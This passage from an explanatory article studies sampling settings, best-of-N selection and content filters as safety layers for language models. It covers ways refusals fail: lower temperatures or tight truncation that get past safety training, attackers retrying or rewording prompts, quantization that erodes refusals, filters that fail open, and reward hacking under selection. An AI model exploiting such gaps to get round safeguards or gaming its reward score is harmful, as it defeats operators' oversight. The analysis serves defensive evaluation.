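# Sampling and filtering as safety layers for deployed language models

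## How a reply is produced and checked

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Chat assistants and coding tools combine such a model with a sampling rule, which uses these probabilities to choose the words of the reply. In many services, other programs also check the request before the model reads it and the reply before the user does. Developers can adjust the sampling rule and the checks without retraining the model, so changes take effect quickly and can differ between applications. This makes both attractive as safety measures, but how much safety they provide depends on what each part of the system can do.

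Suppose a user asks a household assistant, "Can I clean the bath with bleach and vinegar together?" The correct answer is no, because the mixture gives off chlorine gas. The question is harmless and the user needs an answer, but it names the ingredients of a poison, which is the kind of content safety systems are designed to detect.

### The input filter

The request first passes through an input filter, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) that is separate from the model and estimates whether the request is harmful. Most production systems handle safety with separate guard models like this, according to *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026). Both the request and the reply are checked, and each check requires an extra run of the guard model. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* for its Azure OpenAI service lists four main categories (hate, sexual content, violence and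 self-harm) and four severity levels, from safe to high. The bleach question might well register at a low severity under self-harm.

An input filter may check much more than what the user typed. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks on the Claude Fable models also cover memory, files, connected services and web search results, so text the user never wrote can trigger a block.

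Filters make two kinds of mistake. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a filter flags. If 1,000 people ask harmless questions about cleaning products and the filter flags 20 of them, the rate is 2%. The false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that it misses. If 50 people ask how to gas a neighbour and the filter misses 5 of them, the rate is 10%. The two rates have different denominators, so one cannot be calculated from the other.

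The most common way to handle a flagged request is to block it and return a fixed refusal, as *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark of safeguards for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, notes. In that case, the model never runs. Suppose the bleach question passes the filter.

### From probabilities to text

Software now cuts the text into tokens, the units in which the model reads and writes. A token may be a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark: "bleach" might be one token and "ventilation" two. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, often a hundred thousand or more, and for each of them it computes a raw score, or logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax converts the raw scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

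pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The made-up case below shrinks the vocabulary to three candidates for the first word of the reply.

| Token | Raw score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 4 | 54.6 | 70.5% |
| Never | 3 | 20.1 | 26.0% |
| Yes | 1 | 2.7 | 3.5% |

Only the differences between raw scores matter. Adding 10 to all three would leave the last column as it is.

The model outputs a probability for every possible next token, called the token distribution, and a separate sampling rule picks one token from it. The rule could always take the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. It could also reshape the distribution before drawing, with a temperature setting that sharpens or flattens it or with truncation, which removes unlikely tokens. Under a plain random draw, about 35 replies in 1,000 would open with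 "Yes" and so begin a dangerous answer, even though the model puts 96% of its probability on safe ones.

Whichever token comes out, the system appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This loop is autoregressive generation. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of methods for generating text, write the probability of a whole reply as a product with one factor for each token:

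p(reply | request) = p(token 1 | request) × p(token 2 | request, token 1) × …

If "No" has probability 0.705, a comma after it 0.8, and "never" after that 0.5, then the opening "No, never" has probability 0.705 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 0.28. Each probability depends on the text already drawn, so an early draw affects all the later ones. After "Yes", many of the fluent continuations explain why the mixture is fine. Sampling continues until the model emits an end marker, the reply reaches a length limit, or a filter cuts it off.

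Multiplying the token probabilities in this way gives a probability for every possible complete reply. The base policy is this distribution over replies before any steering at decoding time. In the example, about 705 of every 1,000 replies under the base policy open with "No". The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule for choosing actions. The term "base policy" is distinct from "base model", which means a model that has not yet gone through the later stages of training.

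Changing the sampling rule can move the output away from the base policy, and KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far. For a new distribution P and an original Q, Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training of language models, gives the formula as

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

where the sum runs over all outcomes x. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In the three-token example, with natural logarithms, deleting "Yes" and rescaling the other two tokens gives a divergence of 0.036, while forcing every reply to open with "Yes" gives 3.35. So a very small move, by this measure, is enough to remove every dangerous opening. KL divergence counts probability and is blind to harm. Two changes of equal size can differ enormously in what they do to the user.

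### The output filter and what the user sees

An output filter checks the finished reply, either alone or, if the filter is an exchange classifier, together with the request that prompted it. Many services, however, stream text to the user as the model generates it. On Microsoft's service, a streamed reply continues until the filter detects something it should block, so the user may receive only part of an answer. Without streaming, a blocked reply usually comes back empty, with a code showing that the filter blocked it. Microsoft also documents that if the filtering system is down or too slow, the request still completes, unfiltered. An auditor could easily overlook this failure because only an error note inside the response records it.

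Refusals that look the same to a user can have different origins. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes three kinds. A refusal written by the model arrives as ordinary text, one imposed by a classifier carries a special stop reason, and a request that fails an input check returns an error code. The API treats the classifier refusal as a successful response, so monitoring based on error rates will miss it. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the Gemini API returns an error when a safety filter blocks either the input or the response, so the same monitoring would catch those blocks.

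A flagged request can still get an answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a fallback, in which a different Claude model answers a request that a classifier has declined, and the response names the model that produced it.

### What counts as a good reply

So far, "harmful" has meant anything that might be wrong with a reply. The usual fuller list comes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), an Anthropic paper that defines an aligned AI system as one that is helpful, honest and harmless.

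Askell and colleagues call a system helpful if it clearly tries to do the task or answer the question as concisely and efficiently as it can, asks for details it needs, and ideally redirects requests that rest on a misunderstanding. An honest system gives accurate information, including about its own abilities and knowledge, and expresses the right amount of uncertainty, so that claims it makes with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. A harmless system is not offensive or discriminatory, refuses to help with dangerous acts, and takes care with sensitive or consequential advice. Askell and colleagues add that what counts as harmful varies with the culture, the user and the setting, and that whoever deploys the system has to take responsibility for how they define these aims.

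The aims of being helpful, honest and harmless can conflict. If someone asks for help building a bomb to use against other people, a reply that helps the person asking harms the others, however it is worded. Askell and colleagues treat this as more serious than a conflict within one person's interests, such as when an honest remark hurts the listener's feelings. They argue that when only one person is involved, the conflict may be only apparent, because all three aims might reduce to that person's overall good. But a single system cannot be fully aligned with several people who want incompatible things.

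Most filter categories concern harm, although Microsoft also offers a check for statements that the user's source documents do not support, which bears on honesty. Filters largely leave out helpfulness, and an empty reply would pass any filter that checks only for harm.

### Training, decoding and filtering

The probabilities in the bleach example come from two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to continue documents by predicting the next token across a vast body of text. Post-training then teaches it to answer questions. Lambert illustrates the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been pretrained, gives the name and then continues with stray web text about governors, executive orders and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has also been post-trained, names George W. Bush, gives the dates of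 his two terms, and stops.

Much of post-training relies on a reward model, a second model that takes a complete reply and returns a single quality score. It learns from people's comparisons of pairs of replies. For the bleach question, it might give 0.9 to a reply that warns of chlorine gas and suggests using one product at a time, and 0.3 to a bare "No". In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training procedure generates replies, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model's parameters so that the tokens of high-scoring replies become more likely.

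Training of this kind changes the distribution. It might lower the probability of "Yes" from 3.5% to 0.1%, and that new probability would apply wherever the model was asked that question, under any sampling rule. Sampling and filtering act on what the distribution produces, without changing the model's parameters. Google's *Safety and content filters*, the documentation for Gemini on its cloud platform, describes filters as a barrier against harmful output that does not directly influence the model's behaviour. When a filter blocks a reply, the service clears the text and passes no feedback to the model, so the probabilities are the same for the next user who sends that request.

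The same component can serve in more than one of these roles. A model that has learned human preferences can work as a filter, or it can supply the reward signal in training, which Askell and colleagues consider more powerful. Training, decoding and filtering differ in when a score takes effect.

Providers differ in how much they rely on the model's training and how much on filters around it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes combining refusals learned in post-training, classifiers around the model, and later offline detection of misuse. Google leaves the adjustable filters on its recent Gemini models off by default because it considers the models safe enough for most uses, but it keeps a few protections, such as those for child safety, permanently on. Someone auditing an application built on Gemini therefore cannot assume that a harassment filter is running.

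### What each layer can do

A sampler can only choose from the model's probability distribution over tokens. Softmax gives every token some probability, so any reply is possible, but one with a probability of one in a billion will not turn up in practice. Suppose a user asks who makes an obscure drain cleaner, and the model spreads nearly all its probability over five wrong names. Temperature and truncation then affect which wrong name appears. They could help only if "I don't know" also had a substantial probability.

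A reward score lets a system rank several complete replies and return the one with the highest score. A value function extends this to unfinished replies by estimating the final score from the part written so far. Ranking doesn't help when every candidate is wrong. If five replies each give a wrong name, the system returns the one that is worded most convincingly. Lambert also stresses that the score is at best a proxy for what people want, so the top-ranked reply may not be the best one.

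A filter can block a dangerous reply that the sampler and the ranking have both let through, but it does not write a better one. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, distinguish filtering from steering on this basis. In filtering, an external classifier blocks text whose predicted risk is too high but leaves open what the system should generate instead. The replacement may be a fixed refusal or another model's answer. *SEA-SafeguardBench* describes two further options, letting the model answer a flagged request under an added instruction to be careful or rewriting the harmful parts of its output. Apart from the fixed refusal, these options generally rely on a language model to write the replacement, with its own distribution and sampling rule. If the filter wrongly flags the user's bleach question, a fixed refusal will not warn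 them about the gas.

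## Setting temperature and cutting off unlikely tokens

The sampling rule is the easiest layer to adjust. Its two main controls, temperature and truncation, adjust token probabilities without regard to meaning, so their effect on safety depends on which tokens the model already makes likely.

### Temperature

The sampler divides every raw score by the temperature, T, before applying softmax:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

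A temperature of 1 gives the plain softmax. A lower temperature widens the gaps between the scores, making likely tokens more likely. A higher temperature narrows the gaps and shifts probability towards unlikely tokens.

Suppose someone asks how to gas a neighbour, and the model's reply can start with one of three tokens. "Sorry" begins a refusal, while "Sure" and "First" begin instructions.

| Opening | Raw score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
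|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry (refuses) | 3 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Sure (complies) | 1 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| First (complies) | 0 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Halving the temperature squares the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities, so the refusal goes from about 7.4 times as likely as "Sure" at a temperature of 1 to about 55 times as likely at 0.5. This seems like a good reason to run a safety-critical application at a low temperature.

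But lowering the temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely even when that token begins a harmful answer. If the compliant opening "Sure" has a score of 3 and two refusal openings have scores of 1 and 0, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of a refusal from 16% to 2%. Raising it to 1.5 instead increases that chance to 29%.

Lowering the temperature can make a model start complying with a request it usually refuses, because temperature acts on individual tokens and a refusal can begin in many ways. Suppose ten different refusal openings each have a score of 0 and a single compliant opening has a score of 2. At a temperature of 1, the model refuses 58% of the time because the ten small probabilities add up. At 0.5, it refuses only 15% of the time.

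*Q-resafe* (2025), a paper on the safety of compressed models, reports a case in which lowering the temperature from the default of 0.9 to 0.7 was enough to get past the model's safety training. One example cannot show how common this is, and because sampling is random, the result might have been chance. Still, it is evidence against assuming that a lower temperature is automatically safer.

### Greedy decoding, top-k and top-p

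Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest score:

next token = argmaxᵢ sᵢ

The temperature formula approaches greedy decoding as T falls towards zero. At exactly zero it would divide by zero, so software usually treats a temperature of 0 as a request for greedy decoding. In the example with ten refusal openings, the model would comply every time under greedy decoding.

Truncation keeps a set S of the most likely tokens, removes the rest, and rescales what is left so that the probabilities again add up to 1:

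p′ᵢ = pᵢ / Σⱼ∈S pⱼ if token i is in S, and 0 otherwise

Top-k and top-p differ in how they choose S. Top-k always keeps the k most likely tokens, so a top-k of 1 is greedy decoding. Top-p, also known as nucleus sampling, adds tokens in order from the most likely until their total probability reaches p. It therefore keeps few tokens when a few hold most of the probability and many when the probability is spread out.

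Truncation is usually used to remove the long tail of very unlikely tokens. Each of these tokens has little chance of being drawn at any one step, but a reply involves many draws. If the tail holds 1% of the probability at every step, a reply of 300 tokens has a 95% chance of including at least one token from it, and a single odd token can send the rest of the reply off course.

For the request about the neighbour, at a temperature of 1, a top-p of 0.9 keeps "Sorry" and "Sure", since "Sorry" alone reaches only 0.84. Rescaling then raises the chance of a refusal to 0.88. A top-p of 0.8 leaves only "Sorry", so every reply opens with a refusal. With the labels swapped, the same top-p of 0.8 removes both refusals, and every reply opens with compliance. Top-p has a stronger effect than temperature because a removed token cannot appear at that step. The model could still refuse later in the reply,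 though the compliant opening makes that less likely.

The order of the two operations also matters, so two systems with identical settings may behave differently. With a temperature of 1.5 and a top-p of 0.95, applying the temperature first flattens the distribution enough that it takes all three tokens to reach 0.95, and "First" keeps its 10% chance. If the software truncates first, "Sorry" and "Sure" already reach 0.95 together, so "First" can never appear.

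### How often refusals change in practice

In experiments on real models, many refusals depend on the random draw. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The prompts came from AdvBench and HarmBench, two standard collections of harmful requests, and used no jailbreaks (tricks for getting round safety training). Each model answered each prompt under 20 configurations, which combined four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0) with five random seeds, the numbers that start the random draw. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

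Between 18% and 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, received more than one label across the 20 configurations. Larsen calls this a flip. To separate the effect of the seed from that of the temperature, Larsen also counted flips among the five replies at each temperature:

| Temperature | Average | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
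| 0.3 | 13.9% | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 16.8% | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 19.4% | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Many flips are between a refusal and a hedged, partial answer, so not every flip is a move from safe to dangerous. If partial answers count as refusals, the share of prompts that flip across all 20 configurations falls from an average of 24.9% to 11.4%. If they count as compliance, it falls to 17.8%. The flips also cluster in certain subjects. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, with 89% of them getting their most common label in fewer than 16 of 20 replies. None of the 15 self-harm prompts was that unstable. Models are probably least consistent where their training has left the boundary of harm unclear.

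More surprisingly, full compliance was lowest, at 3.0%, at the highest temperature. Larsen suggests that replies at this setting may have been too incoherent to count as help, which would not be much of a safety gain. Another possible explanation, based on the worked example, is that a high temperature makes some normally refused requests succeed and some normally answered requests fail. The average can then stay level or even fall while individual verdicts become less predictable. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

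*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7 and found that the higher setting always raised the average harmfulness score of Llama-based models but made no discernible difference for Mistral-based models. A developer therefore cannot assume that temperature will affect their model the same way it affects another.

Flips occur at a temperature of 0 even though greedy decoding involves no random draw. Larsen checked the texts and found that Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the same reply under all five seeds for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6%. The replies probably differ because of tiny differences in the graphics processors' arithmetic, which can vary with how a server batches requests. For nine prompts, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave different labels to five identical replies from Qwen 2.5, so the judge caused at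 least 9 of that model's 81 flips at temperature 0.

These are small models by current standards, and Larsen leaves open whether larger models are equally unstable. The prompts were also direct requests, and disguised requests might give different results.

### Temperature combined with quantization

Developers who run their own models often use quantization, storing the model's weights at lower precision, for instance in 4 bits each instead of 16. This saves memory and money but slightly changes the raw scores. If it also weakened refusals, a high temperature might weaken them further.

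Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine models from six families at three levels of precision (16, 8 and 4 bits) and six temperatures from 0 to 1.0. A panel of six models judged about 322,000 replies. Reducing precision to 4 bits left the rate of successful attacks unchanged or lower for seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the least safe model to begin with, where the rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

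Temperature was a larger problem than quantization. At a temperature of 1.0, the flip rate reached 53.0% among the vulnerable models, even where the average success rate of attacks changed only modestly. Prasad and Pal also computed an index of whether quantization and higher temperature together did more damage than the sum of their separate effects. It ranged from −0.195 to +0.045, so in most cases the combination was no worse than the sum. They conclude that 8-bit and 4-bit weights can be reasonable for strongly aligned models, but that anyone claiming safety at high temperatures should report how stable the verdicts are over several samples.

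One reason a coarser model would mostly give the same verdicts may be that a small change in scores only matters when two options are nearly tied. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) supports this, although it concerns decision models and not refusals in chat. For one model, questions where the top answer had a probability below 0.7 made up 16.3% of the test set but accounted for 86% of the answers that changed under a 4-bit format and 98% of those that changed under an 8-bit format. The 4-bit version still changed 11 of the 18,125 answers in which the original model was at least 90% confident.

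The reassuring result for weights does not extend to the key–value cache, which stores intermediate results for the tokens a model has already processed and which many servers now quantize too. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested eleven models on 1,894 prompts and found that low precision in the cache could remove refusals without much effect on ordinary quality scores. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, rose by only 3%, so a developer who checks only quality after compression could miss the loss. The precision at which refusals collapsed varied between model families, and the researchers found no setting that was safe for all of them.

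### Why rare failures matter

A low failure rate is less comforting when a user can try again. If each reply has a probability q of being harmful and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one harmful reply in n tries is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 1%, an attacker has a 10% chance of at least one failure in ten tries and a 63% chance in 100. Cutting the rate to 0.1% only raises the number of tries needed for the same 63% chance to about 1,000. An attacker can try again by pressing a "regenerate" button, or make thousands of tries with a script.

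When a model is more likely to refuse than comply, lowering the temperature slows the rise in the chance of a compliant opening over repeated tries. In the first example, the chance on a single try is 16% at a temperature of 1 and 2% at 0.5. Over ten tries, the chance of at least one compliant opening is 82% at the higher temperature and 19% at the lower. Over 100 tries, it reaches 87% even at the lower temperature.

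The calculation assumes that q is the same on every try, and an average over many prompts can be misleading here. Suppose a model complies with 1% of harmful requests overall because it complies half the time with one request in 50 and never with the others. Repeating a randomly chosen request 100 times would then get at least one compliant response only about 2% of the time. But an attacker who finds one of the weak requests will need two tries on average.

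Larsen's data roughly fit this pattern. Out of 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, 454 produced full compliance at least once in 20 replies. For these, the median expected number of tries before the first full compliance was two, and 69% would produce it within five. These figures leave out the other combinations, some of which would probably have produced full compliance eventually. Twenty refusals in a row are not strong evidence that a model will keep refusing, since a request with a 10% chance of full compliance on each try would still produce such a run about 12% of the time.

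With greedy decoding, repeating exactly the same request mostly returns the same reply, so the tries are no longer independent. A refusal tends to hold, but a harmful answer will also come back almost every time. An attacker can still reword the request, which changes all the scores and amounts to a fresh try.

Both the chance of a failure and the expected number of failures matter to the operator of a large service. At a failure rate of 1%, a million harmful requests would lead to about 10,000 harmful replies, even if no user repeated a request.

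### What developers can still set

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, including an attacker, can choose all of these settings. Commercial interfaces increasingly prevent users from changing them.

Anthropic's 2025 models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 accept a temperature or a top-p value, but not both in one request. With Claude Opus 4.7, in April 2026, Anthropic removed almost all control over these settings. According to its migration guide, setting temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value on that model or a later Opus model returns a 400 (invalid request) error. Anthropic's reference for its Ruby library lists small exceptions for old code. The models still accept a temperature of exactly 1.0 or a top-p of 0.99 or more, but they reject any top-k value.

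The restriction now covers much of Anthropic's model range. The *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out all three settings. The small Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October, can also reject them, according to the *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). For the Opus models, Anthropic recommends guiding behaviour through the prompt instead. Developers can also set an effort level, which controls how deeply the model thinks before it answers. This does not replace temperature, because it gives developers no direct control over the randomness of the draw.

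Some developers will miss a temperature of 0 because they relied on it for repeatable results. Anthropic points out that it never guaranteed identical outputs, even on earlier models, which fits Larsen's finding about greedy decoding.

A setting can also be ignored without an error. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies, ignores all three settings on Claude Opus 4.7. Its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same behavior for Claude Sonnet 5. An auditor who finds a temperature of 0.2 in an application's configuration might conclude that the replies are fairly stable, even though the value never reaches the model. Anthropic's error makes the problem obvious. One user of the coding tool Cursor reported such an error when trying to reach Opus 4.7 through Amazon's cloud, because the tool was still sending a temperature.

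Elsewhere, the rules depend on the model. Sample code in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* sets the temperature to 0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model well behind the current Gemini 4. OpenAI advises developers moving to GPT-5.5, also no longer its newest model, to tune the reasoning effort. Providers that keep a control can still change its permitted range. Karnam Venkata Rajeswari, a moderator on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, told a developer in April 2026 that top-p must be greater than 0 and at most 1, and that requests with a value of 0 now fail. Developers who had set top-p to 0 to request greedy decoding would have to change their code.

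Sampling settings can also affect seemingly unrelated safeguards. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts non-default settings, but Anthropic warns that text generated with them might not carry its watermark, a hidden signal that marks text as AI-generated.

### Which settings to fix and record

Where developers can set the temperature, it makes sense to choose it for the task, fix it on the server so that users cannot change it, and test safety at that setting. Results from greedy decoding are weak evidence of how safely an application will behave at a temperature of 0.8. A low temperature is a sensible starting point when consistency matters, although it does not correct false answers. If tests show that the model usually complies with some class of harmful request, changing the temperature will not fix the problem, which needs training or a filter.

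Larsen publishes a full list of settings, which is a good model for a developer's own records. For a self-hosted model the record should include:

- the exact model version, and the precision of its weights and of its key–value cache
- the temperature, top-k and top-p, including any that are switched off, and the order in which the software applies them
- the random seeds and the maximum reply length (512 tokens in Larsen's tests)
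- the system prompt, if there is one, and the template that formats the conversation
- the serving software and its version, the hardware and the batch size
- the model that judged the replies, with its prompt and its own temperature

Larsen ran Claude 3.5 Haiku at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably contributed to the inconsistent labels.

Developers using a commercial model can't find out many of these details, but they can still record the model identifier, the effort level, the date, and whether requests went directly to the provider or through an intermediary. They can also check that the temperature setting works by sending the same open-ended prompt 20 times at a temperature of 0 and 20 times at 1. The responses should be noticeably more varied at 1. If they aren't, the intermediary or the provider may be discarding the value.

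A safety report should also record the number of replies per prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single reply matched the majority verdict of five replies 98.7% of the time at a temperature of 0, but only 90.3% of the time at 1.0. Larsen therefore recommends one reply per prompt for greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. That is enough to learn how a model usually responds but not to rule out rare failures, because a prompt that gets one harmful reply in five still has a majority verdict of "refused". The report should therefore give the number of harmful replies alongside the majority verdict. It should also use far more samples for the most important prompts, because it takes about 300 replies without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate for a prompt is below 1%.

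## Generating several replies and choosing one

Temperature and truncation act on one token at a time, before it is clear how the reply will end. A system can instead generate several complete replies, score them and return the highest-scoring one. This needs no access to the model's parameters or sampling settings, so it works even with commercial models whose settings are locked. It helps only if the model sometimes produces a good reply and that reply gets the highest score.

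### Best-of-N and rejection sampling

Best-of-N has three steps:

1. Draw N replies to the same request independently from the base policy.
2. Score each reply with a reward model.
3. Return the reply with the highest score and discard the others.

With N = 4, the model might answer the bleach question with three bare "No" replies, scoring 0.3 each, and one reply that warns of chlorine gas, scoring 0.9. The user sees only the warning. The score can also combine several qualities. For example, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a weighted measure of harm from the reward.

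Choosing among several replies helps only if the replies differ. Greedy decoding would produce nearly the same text N times, and tight truncation also reduces variety.

Rejection sampling draws replies one at a time and stops at the first whose score reaches a threshold. If a share w of the base policy's replies reach that threshold, the system needs 1/w draws on average, or five when w is 20%. Easy requests take one or two draws, but hard ones can take hundreds, so a practical system needs a limit on the number of draws.

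Best-of-N always returns one of its N replies, even if all of them are dangerous. A system with a threshold can instead reject every reply and return a fixed refusal when it reaches the cap on draws.

### The distribution they approximate

Searching for the highest-scoring text of all would be a mistake, because the reward model is only a proxy and strange texts can score well. The usual goal is therefore a compromise: a high average reward from a distribution that stays close to the base policy. If p is the base policy and q the new distribution over replies y, the goal is to maximize

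Σ q(y) r(y) − β D(q‖p)

where r is the reward and β sets the price of each unit of KL divergence. Training by reinforcement learning from human feedback commonly has the same objective. Writing out the divergence and collecting the terms under one logarithm gives

−β Σ q(y) log( q(y) / (p(y) exp(r(y)/β)) )

The product p(y) exp(r(y)/β) does not add up to 1 over all replies, so let Z be its total and define q\*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. The objective then becomes

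β log Z − β D(q‖q\*)

The first term does not depend on q. The second is optimal when the divergence is zero, which happens only when q equals q\*. The ideal distribution is therefore the base policy with each reply's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and the results rescaled to sum to 1.

The made-up example below applies this to three possible replies to the bleach question.

| Reply | Reward | Base policy | Target, β = 0.5 | Target, β = 0.2 | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
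|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns of chlorine gas | 0.9 | 20% | 46% | 84% | 59% | 97% |
| Bare "No" | 0.3 | 75% | 52% | 16% | 41% | 3% |
| "Yes" | 0 | 5% | 1.9% | 0.2% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

A smaller β and a larger N both favour the best reply, and *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives an explicit relationship between β and N. But best-of-N does not reproduce the target distribution exactly, because it uses only the order of the scores. It returns "Yes", the lowest-scoring reply, only if all four draws are "Yes", however small the gap between its score and the next. The target distribution takes the size of that gap into account and gives "Yes" a small but nonzero probability.

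A form of rejection sampling does reproduce the target. It accepts each draw with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward, as described in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024). However, the number of draws needed can grow exponentially with the range of the reward divided by β, as *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) points out. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a β of 0.1, that means on the order of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, draws.

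### How far selection moves the output

For best-of-N, there is a simple limit on the KL divergence from the base policy:

D ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

Choosing the highest-scoring of N replies gives a KL divergence from the base policy of log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.64 nats for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16 and 3.17 for N = 64. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.) The formula comes from replacing each reply with its rank u, the share of the base policy's replies that score lower. For a single draw, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The highest of N draws has density N·uᴺ⁻¹, and its divergence from the uniform density is log N + (N − 1) × (average of log u). The average of log u for the highest draw is −1/N, which gives the formula.

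Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, though many earlier papers had treated it as exact. The bound is close to the true divergence when every individual reply is very unlikely, but far too high when the model has few distinct replies to give. In the bleach example, the true divergence is 0.39 nats for N = 4, and it can never exceed log 5, or 1.61 nats, however large N is, because the best reply has a probability of one in five.

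Another limit, which is easier to apply to safety, is that best-of-N can multiply the probability of any kind of reply by at most N, because it can return only a reply that the model has drawn. If 0.1% of the base policy's replies to some request are harmful, at most 1.6% will be harmful with N = 16, even if the reward model ranks the harmful ones first. The KL figure alone doesn't guarantee this limit for a particular kind of reply.

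Beirami and colleagues also studied the win rate, or how often the selected reply scores higher than a single ordinary draw, with ties counting as half. For best-of-N it is at most N/(N + 1), because the ordinary draw has at least a one in N + 1 chance of being the best of all N + 1 replies. Rejection sampling with a threshold that 20% of replies reach has a win rate of 90% at a divergence of 1.61 nats, and takes five draws on average. Best of 12 can reach 92% at no more than 1.57 nats, but always takes 12 draws. Best-of-N can therefore achieve a slightly higher win rate than rejection sampling at a similar divergence, but it needs more draws.

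### What the model has to offer

Suppose the selector always picks a good reply when there is one. If each draw has probability p of being good, the chance of at least one good reply in N draws is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, the same formula that applies to an attacker's repeated tries.

| N | p = 20% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 59% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 97% | 1.6% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 6.2% |

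Reaching 95% takes 14 draws in the first case and about 3,000 in the second. A better reward model would not change these numbers, because the selector is already perfect. The model that spread nearly all its probability over five wrong drain-cleaner manufacturers is in the second case or a worse one.

An average over many requests can be misleading here too. If a model answers one request in five perfectly every time and always fails on the others, generating more replies doesn't help.

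Coverage describes how readily the base policy produces good replies. Huang and colleagues measure it with a coefficient, which they calculate by dividing an ideal policy's probability for each reply by the base policy's and averaging this ratio over the ideal policy's replies. If the ideal policy keeps only the good replies, in their original proportions, the coefficient is 1/p, which is 5 in the first case above and 1,000 in the second. They prove that for any selection method there are cases where the shortfall in true reward is at least a quarter of the reward model's typical error times the square root of this coefficient. This is because a reward model can have a small average error on ordinary replies and still be badly wrong about a kind of reply it is almost never given.

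Choosing the best of several replies may do little to block harmful ones. Li and colleagues compared single replies with best-of-20 on AdvBench's harmful requests, using two 7-billion-parameter models that are now old. The share of successful attacks fell from 100% to 95% for Llama 7B and from 71% to 67% for Mistral 7B. A model whose single replies all comply with harmful requests probably produces few refusals to choose from, and the reward model may not have ranked those few first.

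### When more replies make the result worse

As N grows, the quality of the reply chosen by a real reward model often rises at first and then falls, whereas a perfect selector would never do worse with a larger N. This problem is called reward over-optimization or reward hacking. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the top-scoring reply out of hundreds is likely to be one that the reward model overrates.

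Suppose 20% of a model's replies are good and score 0.9, 79% are poor and score 0.3, and 1% are flawed in a way that the reward model mistakes for excellence, so they score 1.0. Best-of-N returns a good reply when it draws at least one good reply and no flawed ones:

| N | 1 | 4 | 14 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good reply | 20% | 57% | 83% | 53% | 8% |

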